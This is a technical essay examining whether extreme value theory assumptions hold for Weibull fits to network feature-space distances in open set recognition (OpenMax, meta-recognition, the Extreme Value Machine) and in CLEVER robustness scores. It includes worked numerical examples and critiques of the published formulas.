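# Whether extreme value theory assumptions hold for distances in deep feature spaces

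## How are extreme value distributions fitted to network distances?

Open set recognition is the task of classifying inputs when some belong to classes that were absent from the training data. Classes with training examples are called known, and the rest unknown. An ordinary neural network classifier cannot do this task because its last step, the softmax function, turns one number per known class into probabilities that sum to one, so every input is assigned to a known class. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) gives examples from a network with a thousand image classes, which labels a picture of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead shark". Rejecting inputs whose highest probability is low helps a little, but researchers have also built "fooling" images, meaningless to a human eye, which networks assign to a known class with near certainty.

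Several methods therefore use distance. For each input, a late layer of the network outputs a list of numbers called the activation vector. The class mean is the average of these vectors over the training examples of a class that the network classified correctly. If an input's vector is much farther from the mean of its predicted class than the vectors of that class's examples are, the input may well belong to no known class.

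It is hard to decide what distance is too large, because distances have no natural unit and their spread differs from class to class. A common approach is to take the largest distances among the known examples, fit a Weibull distribution to them, and use the fitted curve to turn a new distance into a number between 0 and 1. The choice of the Weibull is based on extreme value theory, the branch of probability that hydrologists and climatologists use to study floods and heat waves. Most of that theory comes from two limit theorems.

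### The limit theorem for maxima

Take n independent draws X₁, …, Xₙ from one distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that a draw is at most x, and let Mₙ be the largest of them. The maximum is at most x only if all n draws are, so

P(Mₙ ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ.

As Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, remark, this is not very interesting on its own. As n grows, the right-hand side goes to zero wherever F(x) is below 1, which only means that the maximum creeps towards the endpoint, the largest value a draw can take (possibly infinity). A shape appears only after rescaling. Suppose there are constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ such that

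P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) = F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ → G(x) as n → ∞,

and suppose that G is non-degenerate, meaning that it is not the distribution of a constant. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem then leaves only one possible form for G, the generalized extreme value distribution:

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}, wherever 1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ > 0.

Here μ is the location parameter, σ > 0 the scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp(−(x − μ)/σ)}. The theorem gives the form the limit must take if it exists, but does not guarantee that it exists.

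The sign of ξ separates three families. Each has a simple example for which the limit takes one line of algebra.

| Family | Standard form | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−x)), all x | ξ = 0 | exponential draws, rescaled as Mₙ − log n |
| Fréchet | exp(−x^(−a)), x > 0 | ξ = 1/a | draws with P(X > x) = 1/x for x > 1, rescaled as Mₙ/n |
| Reversed Weibull | exp(−(−x)^a), x < 0 | ξ = −1/a | uniform draws on (0, 1), rescaled as n(Mₙ − 1) |

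For the uniform case, the probability that n(Mₙ − 1) is at most a negative x is (1 + x/n)ⁿ, which tends to eˣ, the reversed Weibull with a = 1. For exponential draws with mean 1, the corresponding probability is (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which tends to the Gumbel form.

A distribution F lies in the domain of attraction of one of these families if the rescaled maxima of draws from F converge to that family. Roughly, the Fréchet domain contains distributions whose upper tail falls off like a power of x. The reversed Weibull domain contains only distributions with a finite upper endpoint, and the Gumbel domain contains most distributions between these two. Bücher and Zhou (2018), in *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach*, list a shape parameter of −1 for the uniform distribution, 1 for the Cauchy, and 0 for the normal, exponential, gamma and ordinary Weibull.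 Smith and Weissman give an example of a distribution that is bounded above but belongs to the Gumbel domain, and one of a continuous distribution that belongs to no domain.

The ordinary Weibull in that table needs separating from the reversed Weibull, because the literature often calls both simply "Weibull". The ordinary one has the distribution function

W(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/λ)^κ), x > 0,

with shape κ and scale λ. It has a lower bound and no upper bound, whereas the reversed Weibull is its mirror image, with an upper bound and no lower one. Smith and Weissman trace the ordinary form to the engineer after whom it is named, who was interested in the strength of materials and treated the strength of a system as the minimum of the strengths of its elements. A minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed, so no second theory is necessary. But the reversal also flips the limit. The ordinary Weibull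 arises as a limit for minima of quantities that have a lower bound, and the reversed Weibull for maxima of quantities that have an upper one.

### Exceedances and blocks

The second theorem concerns all values above a high threshold rather than only the largest. De Haan (1971), in *Weak limits of residual life times*, introduces the idea with a light bulb that has already burned for t hours. If lifetimes are exponential, the bulb's remaining life has the same distribution as the life of a new bulb, whatever t is. For other lifetimes, the distribution of the remaining life depends on t, but with suitable rescaling it may approach a fixed shape as t grows. De Haan found the possible shapes for lifetimes without an upper bound and showed that they arise from exactly the distributions in the Fréchet and Gumbel domains for maxima.

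The full result is the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Let u be a threshold and call X − u, for a draw X that passes u, the exceedance. As u approaches the endpoint of F, the distribution of the exceedances approaches the generalized Pareto distribution,

H(y) = 1 − (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ), y > 0 and 1 + ξy/s > 0,

with a scale s that depends on u, and with 1 − exp(−y/s) as the case ξ = 0. Pickands proved that this happens if and only if F lies in a domain of attraction for maxima. So the two theorems stand or fall together, and the shape ξ is the same in both. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, give the link between the scales as s = σ + ξ(u − μ). When ξ is negative, no exceedance can be larger than −s/ξ, which puts the endpoint of F at u − s/ξ.

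The two theorems lead to two ways of using data. Suppose there are 1,000 distances. The block maxima method divides them into 50 blocks of 20, keeps the largest distance in each block, and fits a generalized extreme value distribution to the 50 maxima. The exceedance method (statisticians say "peaks over threshold") takes the 51st largest distance as its threshold and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the top 50 exceed it. The two methods usually select different distances. If two of the top 50 fall into the same block, the block maxima method keeps at most one of them, while the exceedance method keeps both. The block maxima method also keeps the largest distance from a block that has none of the top 50. Bücher and Zhou find that neither method is better in general. For both, the usual guarantee of consistent estimates assumes that as the number of distances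 n grows, the number of fitted values k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero, so that the fit uses many values, all from the tail.

Real samples are finite, so the limit is only an approximation, and one has to check how good it is. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How long should a block be?*, use 921 daily maximum wind gusts from a station in Southern California to show how the approximation can fail. The strongest recorded gust there was 92 miles per hour. They fitted the generalized extreme value distribution to maxima over blocks of different lengths and extrapolated each fit to the largest gust in 50 years. With one-day blocks, the extrapolation went far beyond anything observed. With two-day blocks, it was still much more spread out than with longer blocks, which roughly agreed on moderate values. Longer blocks bring the data closer to the limit, but they leave fewer maxima,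 which makes the estimates less certain. Belzile and Davison also note that both distributions often fit maxima and exceedances well in practice, but they stress that one has to verify this on the data at hand.

### OpenMax step by step

Bendale and Boult built OpenMax, the best-known method for applying extreme value theory in a deep network, to replace the softmax step. They used AlexNet, an image classifier already trained on the thousand ImageNet 2012 classes, with roughly 1,000 to 1,300 training images per class. Their activation vector comes from the last layer before softmax and has one number per known class.

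Once, after training, OpenMax computes a mean activation vector for each class from the training images that the network classified correctly. Bendale and Boult compare whole vectors, rather than just the score of the winning class, because the scores of related classes rise together. A real image of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for great white sharks and other large fish, while those for birds and baseballs stay low. A fooling image raises the score of one class without reproducing this pattern, so its vector is far from the class mean despite the high score.

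Next comes the fit. OpenMax computes the distance of every correctly classified training image from its class mean, using a weighted combination of Euclidean and cosine distance, and keeps the η largest. The number η is the tail size, 20 in the main experiments. A function called FitHigh then fits a Weibull distribution to these values and returns a shift τ, a shape κ and a scale λ. FitHigh belongs to LibMR, a library written for "meta-recognition", the prediction of a recognition system's failures from its own scores. According to PyPI's *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library*, the software keeps track of how it has translated and flipped the data, so that users can apply the fit correctly to new values. In effect each class ends up with a curve

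W(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ) for d > τ, and W(d) = 0 below τ,

which is near 0 for distances typical of the class and approaches 1 for very large ones.

The use of the Weibull for these distances comes from earlier work on meta-recognition, which applied extreme value theory to the final scores of recognition systems and concluded that those scores follow a Weibull. Bendale and Boult judged such a fit meaningless on softmax outputs, because softmax renormalizes them by design, so they applied the approach to distances between activation vectors instead. They considered thresholding the raw distance, but rejected a single threshold for all classes because activation vectors vary too much from one class to another. This variation is the practical reason for fitting a separate curve to each class.

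At test time OpenMax ranks the known classes by their activation for the new input and revises only the top α of them (10 in the experiments). For the class at rank i it evaluates that class's Weibull curve at the input's distance dᵢ from the class mean, and forms a weight ωᵢ between 0 and 1. It multiplies the activation vᵢ by this weight. Whatever the revised classes lose goes to a new entry for "unknown", the pseudo-activation

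v̂₀ = Σ vᵢ(1 − ωᵢ),

so the total activation stays the same. Softmax then runs over the known classes and the new entry together. OpenMax rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability falls below a threshold ε.

All of this requires a weight that falls as the distance grows. Line 3 of the printed algorithm has the opposite behaviour. It reads

ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · exp(−(‖x − τᵢ‖/λᵢ)^κᵢ).

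The exponential in this line is 1 − W, the upper tail of the Weibull, not W itself. For an input far from the class mean, the exponential goes to 0, the weight goes to 1, and the known classes keep their activation. For an input close to the mean, they lose most of their activation. The conference version, Bendale (2016), has the same formula.

The surrounding text makes the intention clear enough. It says that line 3 uses the Weibull distribution function of the distance between the input and the class mean, scaled by a factor for the rank. The proof that OpenMax is an open set method, on the other hand, treats 1 − ω as a quantity that decreases with distance, which agrees with the printed line but not with the two steps after it, where 1 − ω is the share that passes to "unknown". Probably the same symbol stood for the outlier probability in one place and for the weight in another. There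 is a smaller slip as well, since ‖x − τ‖ subtracts a shift in distance from a vector. A third-party implementation on PyPI likewise describes evaluating the Weibull distribution function at the distance, with the unknown activation starting from zero. The form that does what the method needs is

ωᵢ = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · W(dᵢ).

The rank factor (α − i)/α makes the correction smaller for lower-ranked classes. With α = 10, the top class can lose at most 90% of its activation, the second at most 80%, and the tenth none.

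### One input with numbers

In a toy case with four known classes and α = 3, an input has the activation vector (10, 6, 4, 1). Plain softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.98, so a confidence threshold would accept the input.

Suppose class 1 has mean (14, 2, 0, −3) and class 2 has mean (2, 10, 3, 1). The Euclidean distances from the input to these means are then √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8 and √(64 + 16 + 1 + 0) = 9. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that both classes have the same fitted curve, with τ = 5, λ = 2 and κ = 2.

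For class 1, (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5 and W(8) = 1 − exp(−2.25) = 0.895. The rank factor is 2/3, so the weight is 1 − 0.596 = 0.404 and the activation drops from 10 to 4.04. For class 2, W(9) = 1 − exp(−4) = 0.982 and the rank factor is 1/3, so the activation drops from 6 to 4.04. The activation for class 3 stays at 4 because its rank factor is 0, and the activation for class 4 stays at 1 because it is outside the top three. The total activation removed from classes 1 and 2, 7.93, is assigned to "unknown".

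Softmax over the five values (7.93, 4.04, 4.04, 4, 1) gives "unknown" a probability of 0.94 and class 1 a probability of 0.02, so OpenMax rejects the input. The probability of "unknown" differs from the fitted curve's value of 0.895 because it also depends on the size of the activations and on how much OpenMax reduced the other classes' activations.

If the formula is applied as printed and ‖x − τ‖ is read as the shifted distance, the same input has weights of 0.930 and 0.994. "Unknown" then gets a score of only 0.74 and class 1 keeps a probability of 0.96, so the input is accepted as a member of class 1.

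The working form gives the right result for an input whose activation vector equals the mean of class 1. The distance is 0, so W is 0 and class 1 keeps its full activation of 14. Because the input is far from the mean of class 2, the second-ranked class, 0.67 of that class's activation still moves to "unknown", but this is negligible next to 14.

### Fits of this kind in 2025 and 2026

*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) applies a similar method to industrial plants, where a diagnosis system has to recognise known faults from sensor readings and flag new ones. The same fault can form separate clusters in the network's features when the plant runs in different operating modes, so a single class mean may lie in empty space between them. The method splits each class into clusters and measures the Mahalanobis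 distance, which accounts for the spread and correlation of the features, from an input to the centre of its cluster. It then fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances of correctly classified samples, much as OpenMax does, but uses the distribution function at a new distance directly as the "rejection probability" instead of using it to revise the activations. The system reports an unknown fault when this value exceeds a set threshold.

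*EAGLE* (Peng, Huang and Choi, 2026) detects defects in photographs of manufactured goods. It divides each image into patches, measures the distance from each patch's features to the nearest entry in a store of normal patches, and scores the image by the largest of these distances. Citing the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, it fits a generalized extreme value distribution to the scores of normal training images and sets the decision threshold at the distribution's 0.98 quantile. This is much closer to the block maxima method, with each image as one block, and the data determine which of the three families is fitted. The approach still assumes that the patches of an image behave like independent draws from one distribution.

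OpenMax is also implemented in pytorch-ood, a library of detectors for unfamiliar inputs. In *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.openmax.torch*, the tail size defaults to 25 and α to 10, and the outlier score is the pseudo-activation of the unknown class. A related method, the Extreme Value Machine, instead fits Weibull distributions to the smallest distances between training points of different classes.

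### What the theorems require of these distances

For the theorems to justify a Weibull score on network distances, and for that score to mean what its users take it to mean, the following would have to hold:

- Each fitted value is the maximum of a large block of distances, or else the fit treats the values as exceedances of a threshold.
- The distribution of the distances lies in a domain of attraction, and the fitted family is the one that belongs to that domain. For large distances, the ordinary Weibull and the reversed Weibull are not interchangeable.
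- Where a method fits the smallest distances instead, their distribution near its lower endpoint has the form that leads to a Weibull limit for minima.
- The distances are independent draws from one distribution, or depend on each other only in ways that leave the limit intact.
- The sample is large enough for the limit to be a good approximation, and the tail holds enough values to pin down the parameters.
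- Distances of new inputs from a known class follow the same distribution as the training distances behind the fit.
- The fitted number W(d) is a calibrated probability that the input is unknown, so that among inputs with a score of 0.9, nine in ten really do come from unknown classes. Neither theorem covers this last condition, since both describe draws from a single distribution, here the distances of a known class, and the fit involves no examples of unknown classes.

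## Are the largest distances in a class maxima in the theorem's sense?

The 20 distances that OpenMax fits for each class come from one sample, so only the largest is a maximum. The other 19 are the second largest, third largest and so on, which statisticians call upper order statistics. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem applies only to the maximum, so getting 20 observations from the distribution it describes would require 20 separate samples, with one maximum from each.

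The lower-ranked values follow other distributions. For large n, the number of draws above a suitably rescaled level x is close to a Poisson variable with mean −log G(x), where G is the limit for the maximum. The k-th largest draw is at most x exactly when fewer than k draws lie above x, so

P(k-th largest ≤ x) ≈ G(x) · Σ (−log G(x))ʲ / j!, summed over j = 0, …, k − 1.

At the median of the maximum, where G is 0.5, the distribution function is 0.85 for the second largest value and practically 1 for the twentieth. The values also depend on one another. Belzile and Davison derive this dependence for the most favourable case, in which the single draws already follow a generalized extreme value distribution. Given the maximum, the remaining values then behave like independent draws from that distribution truncated at the maximum.

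Among 1,000 draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the 20 largest range on average from 3.9 to 7.5 and are concentrated toward the lower end. Splitting the same draws into 20 blocks of 50 and taking the largest from each gives the same top value, but the smallest is typically about 2.7. These block maxima cluster around 4, with fewer on either side, so a curve that fits them well will not fit the 20 largest draws, and vice versa.

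### The portfolio argument

In *Meta-Recognition*, the work behind OpenMax's Weibull fit, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010) call tail data "not sufficient justification to invoke the extreme value theorem", since the top N values of a sample from a distribution D still come from D. They grant that treating any analysis of a tail as an extreme value problem seems intuitive.

They consider a recognition system that compares a new image (the probe) with every known class (the gallery) and gives each comparison a similarity score. At most one score is a match. If recognition has succeeded, the match is the top score and should be well above the others. The method therefore sorts the scores, sets the top one aside, fits a Weibull distribution to the next highest scores, and checks whether the top score is an outlier under that fit.

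To apply the theorem, Scheirer and colleagues imagine the gallery split into "portfolios", which are independent subsets of the classes. The best score in each portfolio is a real maximum, so if the portfolios are large, the distribution of these best scores should be close to an extreme value distribution. The highest scores overall are then the highest of these maxima, and Scheirer and colleagues conclude that the theorem covers them. They assume that there are enough classes for the limit to be a good approximation, and that the scores in a portfolio are independent draws from one distribution. They later relax this second assumption to exchangeability.

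The argument splits the pool into portfolios, but the algorithm never does. Splitting the pool would not change its 20 highest scores or their joint distribution. Those scores are all portfolio maxima only if they fall into 20 different portfolios. The table below gives the chance of this for 1,000 independent scores split at random. Its last column shows how close the distribution of portfolio maxima is to its limit in an easy case, uniform scores, where the rescaled maximum of r scores is at most −1 with probability (1 − 1/r)ʳ, which tends to 0.368.

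| Portfolios | Scores in each (r) | Chance that the top 20 are all portfolio maxima | (1 − 1/r)ʳ, limit 0.368 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 3 in 100 million | 0.364 |
| 100 | 10 | 16% | 0.349 |
| 500 | 2 | 82% | 0.250 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

With portfolios of 50, the limit is a good approximation, but on average only about 13 of the top 20 scores are the best in their portfolio. Most of the top scores are portfolio maxima when each portfolio has two scores, but the distribution of the maximum is then far from the limit. Uniform scores are a favorable case because the approximation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the block size. For normal and gamma distributions, according to Bücher and Zhou, it shrinks more slowly than any power of r.

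Given this trade-off, the portfolios in the *Meta-Recognition* experiments are too small. The η highest scores can be maxima of separate portfolios only if there are at least η portfolios, so the average portfolio can hold at most n/η scores. In the tests on face and fingerprint scores, the tail was 75 scores, or 14.5% of the total, which limits the average portfolio to seven scores. In the image retrieval tests, the tail was half of all scores, which limits the average to two.

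The last step would fail even if the portfolios were the right size. The theorem describes the whole set of portfolio maxima, but the argument uses only the top few, which are again upper order statistics.

The idea is sound when the blocks are real. Suppose each known class has many stored images and the system reports only the best score per class. Each class score is then a block maximum, and one could fit an extreme value distribution to all of them, leaving independence aside. The image scores in EAGLE have this form. Belzile and Davison found no satisfactory formal method for checking whether real blocks are long enough, and they propose a likelihood ratio test. If single draws already follow a generalized extreme value distribution, the maximum of m draws has the same shape parameter, and its location and scale change by known amounts. The test compares the largest value in each block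 with the smaller ones to see whether these relations hold.

The meta-recognition method also works rather well. For one face recognition algorithm, its equal error rate in predicting success or failure was about 10%, against 20% for a plain threshold on the score. This is good evidence that comparing the top score with its runners-up helps, but weak evidence for the portfolio argument, since any curve that roughly follows the tail might work as well.

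### From many classes to one class mean

Bendale and Boult do not restate the portfolio argument, and it does not apply to OpenMax without changes. Meta-recognition fits one probe's scores against many classes, nearly all of which are non-matches. OpenMax fits the distances between one class's mean and many images of that class, all of which are matches. An outlier in meta-recognition is a sign that recognition succeeded, while an outlier in OpenMax is a sign that the input may be unknown. OpenMax also has no gallery to split during fitting, and evidence about the tail of non-match scores is of little use for judging how far a class's own members stray from their mean.

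One could split the training images of the class instead, but the reasoning would fail at the same point as before, because OpenMax also pools all the distances and takes the largest. OpenMax does have two advantages over its predecessor. Its distances all belong to one class, which makes a common distribution more plausible than for scores against a thousand different classes. Its tail is also a much smaller share of the data, at 20 of roughly 1,000 distances, or about 2%, compared with between 5% and 50% in the meta-recognition experiments.

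### Exceedances instead of maxima

Vignotto and Engelke make a simpler objection to the Extreme Value Machine, which fits a Weibull distribution to the k smallest distances from a training point to other classes. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) justifies this fit with the Fisher–Tippett theorem and mentions the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem only in a footnote, as another kind of extreme value theorem. Vignotto and Engelke reply that fitting the k most extreme values is a threshold method, so it should rest on the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, which describes exceedances over a threshold. They do not discuss OpenMax, but the same objection applies to its fit to the largest distances.

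Modelling excesses over a threshold solves much of this problem. If the threshold is the 21st largest distance, the amounts by which the top 20 exceed it can be treated as an independent sample from a generalized Pareto distribution, as Bücher and Zhou explain, so there is no need to imagine portfolios. The two theorems hold under the same conditions, so the change requires no extra assumptions. Scheirer and colleagues therefore conceded too much. The top values of a sample do come from D, but for most familiar choices of D, their excesses over a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The earlier work on target detection that they criticise for relying on intuition had used this distribution.

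However, the exceedance theorem justifies fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, while OpenMax fits a shifted Weibull, which belongs to that family only when its shape κ is 1, making it exponential. The theorem also requires the tail to be a small part of the sample. A tail of 2% may well be small enough, but the theorem would not justify a method that fits half of its scores.

OpenMax also inserts the fitted Weibull value W(d) into its weights without converting it to a probability for a single distance. A curve fitted to the top 20 of 1,000 distances describes only distances already in the top 2%, so where it reaches 0.5, half of that 2%, or 1% of the class, lies farther out. For a curve G fitted to the maxima of 50 distances, the distribution of single distances is F(d) ≈ G(d)^(1/50), and a value of 0.5 means that 1.4% of the class lies farther out. Bücher and Zhou give formulas of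 this kind for converting either fit to single draws. If the Weibull describes the 20 values well, a genuine class member at the 99th percentile of distance gets a W of about 0.5, and its class, if ranked first, loses 45% of its activation.

### CLEVER, a score built on real block maxima

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies the block maxima method to a neural network, but for a different purpose. Its CLEVER score estimates how much an input must change before the network's decision can change. Let g(x) be the lead of the predicted class over a rival class. If g is nowhere steeper than L near the input x₀, no change smaller than g(x₀)/L can close the lead. L, the local Lipschitz constant, is the largest norm of the gradient of g in a ball around x₀. Searching the whole ball is infeasible, so CLEVER draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points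 from it and keeps the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a reversed Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and uses the fitted upper endpoint as its estimate of L.

Much of what OpenMax has to assume is true here by construction, because the points are drawn independently and uniformly from the ball and every fitted value is the maximum of a large block. *On the block maxima method in extreme value theory* (2013) remarks that users of block maxima usually take the fit for granted, but Weng and colleagues tested theirs for each image on 11 networks. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions. Between 93.3% and 100% of the fits passed at the 5% level, depending on the network and setting.

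That is encouraging, but the test was probably lenient. At the 5% level, it should reject about one in twenty fits even when the distribution is right, yet it rejected none for several networks. One would expect this when the same data are used to estimate the parameters and test the fit. The test also checks the fit for the bulk of the maxima, whereas CLEVER uses the distribution's endpoint, which lies beyond all of them.

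Even here the theorem does not strictly apply to every network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer of such units, the gradient norm takes only finitely many values. As the batches grow, their maximum reaches the largest of these values, and no rescaling gives a non-degenerate limit. The number of values can be enormous, so a reversed Weibull may still fit well at a batch size of 1,024, but the evidence for it then comes from the tests, not the theorem.

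Real blocks have not made the estimates reliable either. For the network Inception-v3, the CLEVER score was larger than a change that an attack had already found for up to 25% of the images, so it cannot have been a lower bound for them. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a more drastic failure. If the network first rounds its input to a fine staircase, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Random points miss the jumps, so the network gets a high CLEVER score even though it may not be robust. Replacing the jumps with very steep ramps makes the function continuous, as the method requires, but the sample still almost never hits a ramp. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is meant for designers who know their own network and can ignore the rounding when they compute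 gradients. With this correction, rounding the input of an ImageNet network did not raise its score. The correction cannot help with steep regions that nobody knows about and that the sample misses.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) measured CLEVER's error on networks small enough for an exact calculation. On networks that tell handwritten ones from sevens, CLEVER's estimate of L was 37% too low, which inflates the robustness score by a factor of about 1.6. The largest sampled gradient norm, used without extreme value theory, was 42% too low, so the extrapolation helped little. On synthetic data, the largest sampled norm was 33% too low, while CLEVER's extrapolation overshot by 28%. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports much better results on average, with CLEVER's estimates only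 about 1% below those of a method that gives guaranteed bounds. But at one point in the training of a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER estimated the constant at about 127, although its estimates at all other points were below 4. Only the guaranteed method could show that the jump was an error.

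## Is the Weibull the right distribution for the largest distances?

For the largest values in a sample, neither limit theorem leads to the ordinary Weibull, except in one special case. Maxima of a bounded quantity can converge to the reversed Weibull, which has an upper bound, but OpenMax fits the ordinary Weibull, which has only a lower bound. MathWorks' *Three-Parameter Weibull Distribution* shows that a Weibull with a location parameter has zero density up to that parameter and positive density everywhere above it. The fitted curve therefore leaves some probability beyond any distance. The ordinary Weibull suits the smallest distances, and *The Extreme Value Machine* fits it to those after halving each distance.

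Scheirer and colleagues pair the two families correctly in their theory, but their algorithm fits an ordinary Weibull (or a generalized extreme value distribution) to the highest scores. OpenMax adopted the Weibull from their work.

The exceedance theorem does not justify this choice, since a Weibull that starts at the threshold is a generalized Pareto only at κ = 1. For other values of κ, the two differ in the hazard rate of an exceedance y, which is the density at y divided by the chance of exceeding y. For the generalized Pareto it is 1/(s + ξy), which starts at 1/s. For the Weibull it is (κ/λ)(y/λ)^(κ−1), which starts at zero if κ is above 1 and at infinity if κ is below 1. But the threshold is just the 21st largest distance, and there is no reason for the hazard rate to be zero or infinite there.

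Unless κ = 1, a Weibull that starts at the threshold can also be exactly right for at most one tail size. If the top 20 distances follow one with κ different from 1, the top 10 cannot follow a Weibull that starts at their own higher threshold. The generalized Pareto does not have this limitation, because if exceedances of one threshold follow it, exceedances of any higher threshold do too, with the same ξ.

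### Bounded scores without a Weibull limit

Scheirer and colleagues justify the Weibull mainly by arguing that recognition scores are bounded. They conclude that the limit is a Weibull whatever distribution the scores follow, and their examples are a truncated binomial, a truncated mixture of Gaussians and any bounded distribution with several peaks.

For its maxima to have a reversed Weibull limit, a distribution must be bounded above, and the probability of landing within ε of the upper endpoint must shrink roughly like a power of ε. The truncated mixture of Gaussians meets the second condition because its density is still positive at the truncation point, and its limit has ξ = −1. The truncated binomial fails it because, like the gradient norms of a small ReLU network, it takes only finitely many values, so its maxima have no non-degenerate limit.

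Other bounded distributions have a Gumbel limit. Let T be exponential with mean 1 and let X = T/(1 + T), which is always below 1. The largest of n draws of T is about log n + Z, where Z has a Gumbel distribution. The largest X is therefore

1 − 1/(1 + log n + Z) ≈ log n/(1 + log n) + Z/(1 + log n)²,

which is again a Gumbel variable after rescaling. Transformations like this one are a common way to turn an unbounded distance into a score between 0 and 1. If T has a power-law tail instead, with P(T > t) = 1/t, the same transformation gives a reversed Weibull limit. So the upper bound of X says nothing about which limit applies.

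Some continuous bounded distributions also have no extreme value limit. An example is X = 1 − e^(−T) with P(T > t) = 1/(1 + t). The largest of n draws of T grows in proportion to n, and so does its variation from sample to sample. The gap between the largest X and 1 therefore varies by ever larger factors as n grows, so no linear rescaling gives the largest X a nondegenerate limit.

Even when the limiting distribution is a reversed Weibull, it may be irrelevant at realistic sample sizes. Bendale and Boult allow that network activations might in theory be bounded, and they are bounded if the network has finite weights and its input pixels have a fixed range. But the bound can lie far beyond any distance observed in practice. Suppose that distances satisfy P(distance > r) = exp(−r²/2) up to a cut at r = 10. Without the cut, only about 2 in 10²² draws would exceed 10, so a sample would need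 around 10²¹ distances before the bound affected its maximum. In smaller samples, the maxima look like those of an unbounded distribution in the Gumbel domain.

### Where the fitted curve starts

A shifted Weibull has a third parameter, the origin τ, and the choice of τ can matter more than the choice of family. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the data most probable. It does not work if τ is set exactly at the smallest of the fitted distances, because the density there is infinite when the shape κ is below 1 and zero when κ is above 1. Estimating τ along with the other parameters can also fail. TIBCO's *Weibull and Reliability/Failure Time Analysis* notes that no maximum likelihood solution exists when κ is below 1. For likelihoods with several peaks, it repeats the statistician Lawless's advice to set τ at the smallest value or slightly below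 it.

The fitted Weibull depends on how far the origin lies below the threshold. The next table shows the maximum-likelihood fit for three positions of the origin, assuming exponential exceedances with mean m and a sample large enough that sampling error is negligible. A correct curve for the tail would have the values in the first row.

| Distance from the origin up to the smallest fitted value | κ | W at the smallest value | W at the median of the tail | W where 5% of the tail lies farther out |
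|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| m | 2.1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| many times m | very large | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.91 |

When the origin is far below the data, the Weibull is skewed the wrong way, with a long lower tail and a short upper one. An input at the threshold where the tail begins then gets a W of 0.32 instead of 0, and if its class ranks first, OpenMax removes 29% of that class's activation. Inputs below the threshold also lose some activation, since W is still 0.19 at a distance m below it.

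The position of the origin also determines whether the unit of distance matters. If the gap between the origin and the smallest value scales with the distances, changing the unit multiplies λ by the same factor and leaves κ and W unchanged. If the gap is a fixed number, W depends on the unit. With a gap of 1, distances with a mean exceedance of 1 give the second row of the table. Dividing those distances by 100 gives almost exactly the third row, and multiplying them by 100 gives roughly the first.

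Bendale and Boult describe τ as a parameter for shifting the data but give no rule for choosing it. The library's PyPI page gives no amount either. In the notes published with their code, Bendale and Boult add that LibMR's Weibull fit differs slightly from that of MATLAB's standard function. These sources don't establish whether FitHigh depends on the unit of distance, but users can check the installed version by multiplying all distances by 100, refitting, and comparing W at corresponding points.

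### Gaussian features in two dimensions

A case with a known answer shows how much the choice of family costs when the origin is at the threshold. Suppose a class has two features, each an independent Gaussian with variance 1, and distances run from the true mean. Then P(distance > r) = exp(−r²/2). With 1,000 distances and a tail of 20, the threshold u is the distance that 2% of the class exceeds, so exp(−u²/2) = 0.02 and u = 2.80. The chance that an exceedance is larger than y is

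exp(−(u + y)²/2)/exp(−u²/2) = exp(−uy − y²/2).

The theorem's limit for this distribution is exponential and keeps only the first term, exp(−uy). At y = 1 the true chance is 0.037, but the limit gives 0.061. The next table also includes two fits to the exact distribution of the exceedances, a Weibull fitted by maximum likelihood (κ = 1.06, λ = 0.33) and a generalized Pareto with the correct mean and variance (ξ = −0.09).

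| Exceedance y | True chance of a larger one | Exponential limit | Fitted Weibull | Fitted generalized Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.475 | 0.481 |
| 0.5 | 0.218 | 0.247 | 0.212 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 |

The limit is the worst of the three approximations because convergence is extremely slow. When the limit gives an exceedance a 5% chance, the true chance is within 10% of that figure only if the top 20 are the largest of roughly 35 billion distances. The fitted curves do better because their extra parameter can offset part of the error. The generalized Pareto is slightly more accurate than the Weibull up to y = 1, but its negative ξ implies an upper endpoint at a distance of about 6.7, which the true distribution does not have.

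The result is similar with 1,000 independent Gaussian features, where the distances are close to normally distributed. The chance that an exceedance is more than three times the average exceedance is 0.040, compared with 0.042 in two dimensions and 0.050 for an exponential distribution.

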